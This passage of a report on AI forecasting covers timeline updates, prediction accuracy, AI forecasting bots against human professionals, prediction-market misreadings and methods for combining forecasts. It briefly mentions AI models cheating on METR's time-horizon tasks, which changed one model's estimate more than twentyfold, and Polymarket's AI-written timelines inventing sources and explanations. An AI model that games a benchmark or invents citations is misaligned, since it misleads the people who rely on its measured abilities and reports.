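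*AI 2027* could therefore be too fast on benchmark scores and too slow on AI's contribution to research. That would be odd, because the scenario treats better scores as the cause of faster research. Coding agents may have become useful at a lower level of ability than its authors expected, or METR's estimate may be too high.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead have changed their forecasts several times in 2026, so any citation of them should give the forecast's date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would give up all its software engineers to keep had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had also cut their estimates of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that forecasting from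 time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding. By November, all of them thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027.

### Eight years of annual predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and has since graded, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for those partly right.

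The authors publish a reason for each grade, so others can challenge it, but nobody independent assigns the grades. Partial grades leave the most room for favouritism. They matter most for the 2025 predictions, where they made up five of the ten grades, alongside two hits and three misses.

A 48% hit rate could show skill, because many of the predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. If such events normally happen one time in ten, getting half of them right would be impressive. But the predictions don't come with probabilities, so it's impossible to calculate a Brier score or to tell whether the authors were more confident about the ones that came true.

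The report's accuracy varies by subject. In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, those about what companies would do and how people would use AI scored 75%, and those about research scored 63%, with half credit for partly correct predictions. Predictions about geopolitics and investment each scored 38%, but there were only four in each category. Many of the misses were right about the direction and wrong about the date, much like lab leaders' forecasts. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which happened eventually but not within a year.

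### How an AI forecaster works

Language models can produce a probability for almost any question, but the better forecasting systems combine the model with several other steps. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

Several copies of the model research the question separately. Each decides what to search for in news sources, reads the results, searches again if necessary and gives a probability. Their probabilities often differ because one copy may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate, so a single run is unreliable.

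The next step is to combine the forecasts, and a simple average works well. Using a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number made the results worse, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Bridgewater's researchers had more success with a supervisor model that looks for points where the copies differ and runs new searches to settle them. For example, if the copies differ on whether a company has already announced a product, the supervisor can check.

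Finally, the system corrects for the models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps because of how companies train them. The correction has the same form as the one Le fitted to market prices. With an intercept of zero and a slope of 2, for example, a forecast of 60% becomes 69% and one of 80% becomes 94%. The system has to learn the right slope from past questions, so the correction could make forecasts worse on a subject where the model is already overconfident.

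### Have AI forecasters caught up with people?

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and other sources. Alur and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between their system and the superforecasters, though a difference may still exist.

The system did less well on a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, where it was slightly less accurate than the market price. Combining its forecasts with the market price gave more accurate results than the price alone, so the system had picked up information that traders had missed or underweighted. For someone who can already see a market price, that is more useful than a system that matches superforecasters.

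Good Judgment's complaint that the Institute's summary left out qualifications is about presentation and doesn't contradict the ForecastBench scores. The choice of questions is a more serious limit on any claim of parity. Alur and colleagues themselves point out that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to questions that matter for policy or business.

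Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered a third of the questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of a team of top bots.

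For yes-or-no questions, the comparison takes the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the professionals' figure from the bots' and multiplies by 100. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Shared questions | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

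The bots would score −20 if they gave 57% to outcomes that the professionals gave 70%, and −1.25 if they gave about 69%. The improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although the two tournaments used different questions. The first four tournaments showed no clear trend, so the bots seem to have caught up in under a year.

The professionals still had an advantage in spring 2026. Their team was more accurate than the bot team on 64% of the questions, and nine of its ten members beat every individual bot. The average gap was small because the bots won by larger margins when they won, and Metaculus couldn't rule out that the two teams were equally good. Bots may well have passed the professionals since, because the strongest models in that tournament are now several generations old.

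The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots did better, scoring about −2, but adding dozens of weaker bots made the team's forecast worse.

### Questions whose answers are already known

Testing a bot on future questions is slow, so many researchers use questions that have already resolved and ask the bot to forecast them as if they were still open. The bot can then get a good score by remembering or reading the answer. It may have learned the answer during training, or its search for old news may return a page that someone updated later or a later article that mentions the result.

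Alur and colleagues built a tool to detect such leaks. They also ran their system on open markets, where the answer didn't exist yet, and it was competitive with market prices, though they call the sample modest.

Li, Li and Cong tried to avoid leaked answers by giving the models no search tools and separating questions that resolved after mid-2025 from older ones. But that dividing line was too early for three of the four Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had training data up to January 2026, so it could have seen some of the answers. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score with data only up to March 2025, so leaks don't seem to have helped the other three much overall. However, Li and colleagues also found that the models did relatively well on prominent events that resolved before the cutoff and relatively badly on those that resolved after it, which suggests that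 memory helps with famous questions.

### No separate score for AI questions

None of these studies appears to score AI forecasters specifically on AI questions. AI is one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament, which gives no results by category. In Li and colleagues' science and technology category, Opus 4.1 scored 0.159, better than its overall 0.183, but the category has only 95 questions and isn't limited to AI.

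AI forecasters that score well on general questions may not do as well on questions about AI. Metaculus prompts its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions, but it would have hurt forecasts of AI benchmarks, where recent forecasters have mostly expected too little change. A model's training data also ends months before the forecast, so without good searches its forecasts may not reflect how capable the latest systems are.

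The table lists these methods alongside some of the earlier results. Only the rows marked "yes" compare two methods on the same questions. Of those, the rows comparing bots with people cover many subjects, while the rows limited to AI involve very few outcomes.

| Method | Question type | Horizon | Sample | Result | Same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR trend, doubling every seven months | Length of software tasks | 21 months | 1 outcome | About five times too low | No |
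| METR trend since 2023 against LEAP experts | 80% time horizon | 8 months | 1 outcome, provisional | Trend probably closer | Yes |
| AI Digest survey against no change | AI benchmarks and revenue | 1 year | 6 outcomes | Survey closer on all six | Yes |
| *AI 2027* | Mostly AI capabilities | Under 1 year | 2025 predictions | 65 to 75% of predicted pace | No |
| State of AI Report | Research, business and politics | 1 year | 69 predictions | 33 hits, 13 partials, 23 misses | No |
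| Lab leaders | AI capabilities | 6 months to several years | 10 statements | Clear forecasts mostly too early | No |
| 2022 tournament medians against trend | Four subjects, including AI | Up to 3 years | 38 questions | No clear difference | Yes |
| Kalshi against economists | US unemployment rate | Day of release | Monthly figures since 2022 | About equal | Yes |
| AIA Forecaster against superforecasters | General, from ForecastBench | Varies | Benchmark questions | No detectable difference | Yes |
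| AIA Forecaster against market prices | General, from busy markets | Varies | 1,610 questions | Market slightly better, mixture best | Yes |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, 2025 | General | A few months | 93 questions | Professionals clearly better | Yes |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, 2026 | General | Under 5 months | 99 questions | Professionals narrowly ahead, within chance | Yes |

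## How should prices, statements and surveys be combined?

Averaging several forecasts usually gives a better one if they are about the same event and aren't copies of each other. People who quote AI forecasts often overlook both conditions.

### What the quoted figures measured

On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted a "6% chance the AI bubble bursts by end of year". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) turned this into a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December", and suggested that anyone waiting for a sell-off was betting against the crowd.

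The contract could pay nothing even in a severe sell-off. Under the rules Accrue displays, "yes" pays only if three conditions on a list are met, regardless of press reports of a downturn. The list includes OpenAI being acquired, the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip falling to $1 for five days, and a major hardware supplier's share price falling 50% from its peak. AI shares could fall 40% without meeting any of those three.

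24/7 Wall St. trusted the figure because it reflected "actual dollars at risk". Traders had exchanged $2.9 million on the three versions of the contract, but only $4,000 in the 24 hours before Accrue's reading.

A private bet defined a crash very differently. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed on odds that imply a 17% chance of a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as two of three collapses in revenue, such as OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion. Averaging the 6% and the 17% would not give the probability of either event.

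Quoting leaders' remarks as a timeline can also change their meaning. In a policy report for the think tank RAND, Sarma and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". That is the earliest date he thought possible, but they treat it as a timeline that he "reaffirmed" at Davos in January 2026. They also cite Anthropic's March 2025 prediction of such systems by early 2027, although Amodei allowed up to four years at the Council on Foreign Relations that month.

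The RAND report's summary also uses a survey median to represent expert opinion, giving 2047 as the date for high-level machine intelligence in "the most recent" large expert survey. The summary cites the survey by its 2025 publication date, but the experts answered in 2023, more than two years before RAND published the report. The report also defines the target in two ways. In the summary, as in the survey question behind the 2047 date, machines have to outperform people at every task. In a later chapter, they only have to do most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier. Sarma and colleagues do acknowledge that experts are divided, and that framing the same definition differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

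### Titles, missing details and convenient choices

Headlines often report something close to a contract's title instead of what its rules cover. Kubinec's *Prediction markets*, a December 2025 newsletter, had the headline "Google to win 2026 AI race". It cited Polymarket's traders, who gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June. Those contracts covered only Arena's user vote on those two dates. Anthropic won both, so the squared errors of the Google forecasts were 0.55 and 0.42. The June market had reversed by about the middle of that month, when Anthropic's contract cost 85 cents, according to a list of markets in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*.

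Kubinec warned readers not to trust the markets too much. He found it suspicious that traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being acquired by the end of 2026. If a site's traders look badly informed about one AI question, there is reason to doubt its more plausible prices too.

A price is also hard to use without its rules, date and trading volume. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called that figure "far too high" for investors to ignore, but gave no definition of a pause and no trading volume. A short break in one training run and an indefinite halt would have very different effects on chip suppliers. Volume matters because some well-known contracts are small. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026 had drawn only 504 traders and $78,000, by Struct's count.

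Many people now see market prices without ever seeing the rules. Polymarket supplies its probabilities to *The Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's* through a partnership with their owner, Dow Jones, according to CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026). Polymarket also publishes AI-written timelines to explain why prices moved. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center examined the timelines of 152 large markets and found invented links to Associated Press stories in almost a third of the markets that had annotations. One timeline attributed a 40% fall in Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's price to a fundraising shortfall in a presidential campaign she had never announced. The price movements were real, so a commentator could easily repeat a correct figure with a false explanation.

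People also often mistake a forecast about benchmarks for a forecast about work. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although they thought the tools had made them 20% faster. AI agents have improved greatly since then, but higher coding scores still affect jobs only through changes in productivity, demand and hiring.

Anyone can support a favourite company by choosing which source to quote. In August 2026, for example, an Anthropic supporter could have quoted Kalshi's price of nearly 60 cents on the LiveBench coding contract, while an OpenAI supporter could have quoted the 35% from the panel that 商傳媒 described. Most panel members thought OpenAI might still overtake Anthropic by releasing a new Codex model. The fairest summary would give both figures and explain why they differ.

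### Counting one source several times

Several markets can agree because their prices follow one another. Before the 2024 US election, Polymarket and other real-money exchanges gave Donald Trump a chance of about 60%, while Metaculus gave him 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* argues that the smaller exchanges were probably following Polymarket, because traders profit from price differences until the prices converge. Polymarket's own price had risen after one French trader bet an estimated $30 million to $75 million on Trump, so treating the exchanges as independent evidence largely meant counting his opinion several times.

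Trump's victory was only weak evidence that the trader's information was better. A reader who had been 90% sure that Metaculus' 50% was the better forecast should still have been 88% sure after the result, because a 60% forecast gave his win only 1.2 times the probability that a 50% forecast did.

AI forecasts are linked in similar ways. Traders react to lab leaders' remarks, survey respondents can look up prices, and AI forecasters may find both when they search for news. Information can also reach the market before a leader speaks. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. If those traders had inside information, a public hint from Altman that week would have added little to what the price already reflected.

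Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as "independent" approaches whose agreement strengthens the case for earlier AGI. The methods differ, but the people using them read much of the same news, so the approaches are not fully independent. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this problem for companies, whose spending and bold forecasts can reinforce each other.

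ForecastBench provides the clearest data on double counting. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters and the AI systems in ForecastBench's main ranking saw the market price before they answered the market questions. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Without the price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index, where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 for repeating it.

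Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. That comparison slightly favors the market, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the question set. But 75% of the entries on the published leaderboard also failed to beat the older price. Averaging a market price with one of these AI forecasts can therefore mean averaging it with a slightly worse copy of itself.

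Treating forecasts that copy one another as independent evidence can make the combined forecast much too confident. Suppose the base rate for an event is 20%, and a market, a survey and an AI forecaster each give it 40%. Moving from 20% to 40% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Applying that ratio once for each source raises the probability to about 83%, even if the survey and the AI forecaster only copied the market.

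| How the three sources are related | Combined chance |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 83% |
| Evidence with a correlation of 0.8 | 44% |
| All repeating one interview | 40% |

The first row multiplies the odds by 2.7 three times. The second row treats the three sources as carrying about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. Correlation between the sources should also widen the range around the forecast. If each source is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of three independent sources is typically wrong by 5.8 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 9.3 points, which is barely better than one source.

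### Does combining help?

Combining sources seems to help when they differ enough. Aaron Brown compared superforecasters with Polymarket in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. He calculated that the best mixture, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters and 40% on Polymarket, beat either one alone. Someone who traded on every difference between the two would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar bets.

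*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on 1,756 daily forecasts. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159 (lower is better). The sample is much smaller than the number of forecasts suggests, because they concerned only 25 interest-rate meetings at four central banks. Karvetski, who wrote the paper, works for Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result.

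Brown's test was also easy for the mixture to pass. If someone chooses the best weights after seeing the outcomes, the mixture can't do worse than either source, because one option is to give a single source all the weight. Brown doesn't report testing the 60/40 split on later meetings. Polymarket's 40% weight suggests that its prices contained information the superforecasters had missed, but confirming this would take new data.

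There is little reason to copy the exact weights for AI. Interest-rate decisions have a long history and few possible outcomes, and superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI benchmarks were poor. Small differences in the weights also hardly change the result. If superforecasters say 30% and a market says 50%, giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight produces a forecast of 38%, while equal weights produce 40%.

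Better evidence comes from the AIA Forecaster, whose forecasts combined with market prices were more accurate than the prices alone, and from the medians in the 2022 tournament. Neither result measures how much combining helps on questions about AI.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

A common way to combine probabilities is to average their log-odds:

logit(*P*) = *w*₁ logit(*p*₁) + *w*₂ logit(*p*₂) + *w*₃ logit(*p*₃)

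The weights *w* add up to 1. This method gives confident forecasts more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, the ordinary average of 2% and 20% is 11%, but their log-odds average is about 7%. But one badly overconfident source can dominate the result. Combining a 0.1% forecast with a 50% forecast gives only 3%, so it makes sense to limit extreme inputs, perhaps to between 2% and 98%, unless there is strong evidence for them.

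The example below is a forecast of whether METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, by December 31, 2027. The trends come from METR, but the market price, survey and leader's remark are invented.

The criteria should be fixed. The answer is based on METR's central estimate, however wide its margin of error. Attempts that METR classes as cheating count as failures. If METR publishes no suitable figure, the answer is no.

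**The forecast starts from METR's trend.** If the best models had a time horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026, they would need two more doublings to reach the threshold. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they would get there in early July 2027. METR's trend since 2023 gives mid-August, its trend since 2019 gives the last week of December, and its original seven-month estimate gives late January 2028. The faster trends fit recent models better, so a 75% chance that models reach the threshold in time is reasonable. METR might fail to measure such long tasks, though, and assuming an 85% chance that it publishes a usable figure lowers the forecast to 64%.

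Suppose traders can buy "yes" for 60 cents and sell it for 50, and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. Over 13 months, buying "yes" is worthwhile only if the event's probability is above 63%, and buying "no" only if it is below 47%. The prices are consistent with any probability in between, so 55% is a fair midpoint. Le's average correction for long-dated contracts would add less than two points, and it wasn't estimated from AI markets. Thin trading is a reason to give the price less weight, but not to move it up or down.

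**Each forecast should include the statement only once.** Suppose a survey in September gave a median of 40%, and in October a lab leader predicted that AI would reach the threshold in 2027. A likelihood ratio of 1.33, used earlier for a leader who often makes bold claims, raises the trend forecast from 64% to 70% and the survey from 40% to 47%. The market price is from December, after traders had time to react to the remark, so adjusting it as well could count the statement twice.

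| Source | Chance after adjustment | Log-odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | 70% | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Market price | 55% | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Expert survey | 47% | −0.12 | 0.2 |
| **Combined** | **61%** | **0.46** | **1.0** |

The weights are a judgment. The trend gets the most weight because extrapolation has recently predicted time horizons better than expert panels have, and the survey gets the least because it came before METR's November results. Equal weights would give 58%, so the choice of weights affects the result less than the trend estimate does.

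A forecaster has to submit one number for scoring, but a range shows how much that number depends on the assumptions. The lower end of the market's range, a 55% chance of reaching the threshold and no adjustment for the remark give 46%. The upper end and a 90% chance give 71%. Unclear wording would widen the forecast range further. If the rules didn't cover cheating, which changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, there might be up to a 25% chance of a lenient ruling, which would almost certainly make the answer yes. That would raise the top of the range to about 77%.

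### When to make an average more extreme

Some forecasters "extremize" an average, pushing it further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1, much as Le's correction does for prices. This helps when each source has only part of the evidence. Suppose the base rate is 50%, and two people each see a different clue that justifies 70%. Someone who had both clues would say 84%, but the average of their forecasts is 70%. If they saw the same clue, 70% is correct and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

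Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose an event normally happens 10% of the time, and two people with different clues each say 30%. Both clues make the event more likely, and together they justify a forecast of 62%. Extremizing the 30% average by doubling its log-odds would lower it to 16%.

Brown's central bank data offer some support for extremizing. Events that superforecasters or Polymarket put below 20% almost never happened, and those above 80% almost always did. On AI, extremizing could have made forecasts less accurate. Multiplying the log-odds of the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold by 1.5 would have lowered it to 0.4% and worsened the logarithmic score from 3.8 to 5.6.

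Combining forecasts can also easily correct the same error twice. A price adjusted with Le's formula and a forecast from the AIA Forecaster have both already been extremized, so extremizing their average would repeat the correction. For the METR question, the three inputs depend heavily on the same measurements, so the combined forecast should stay at 61% rather than be raised to 65% by multiplying its log-odds by 1.32.
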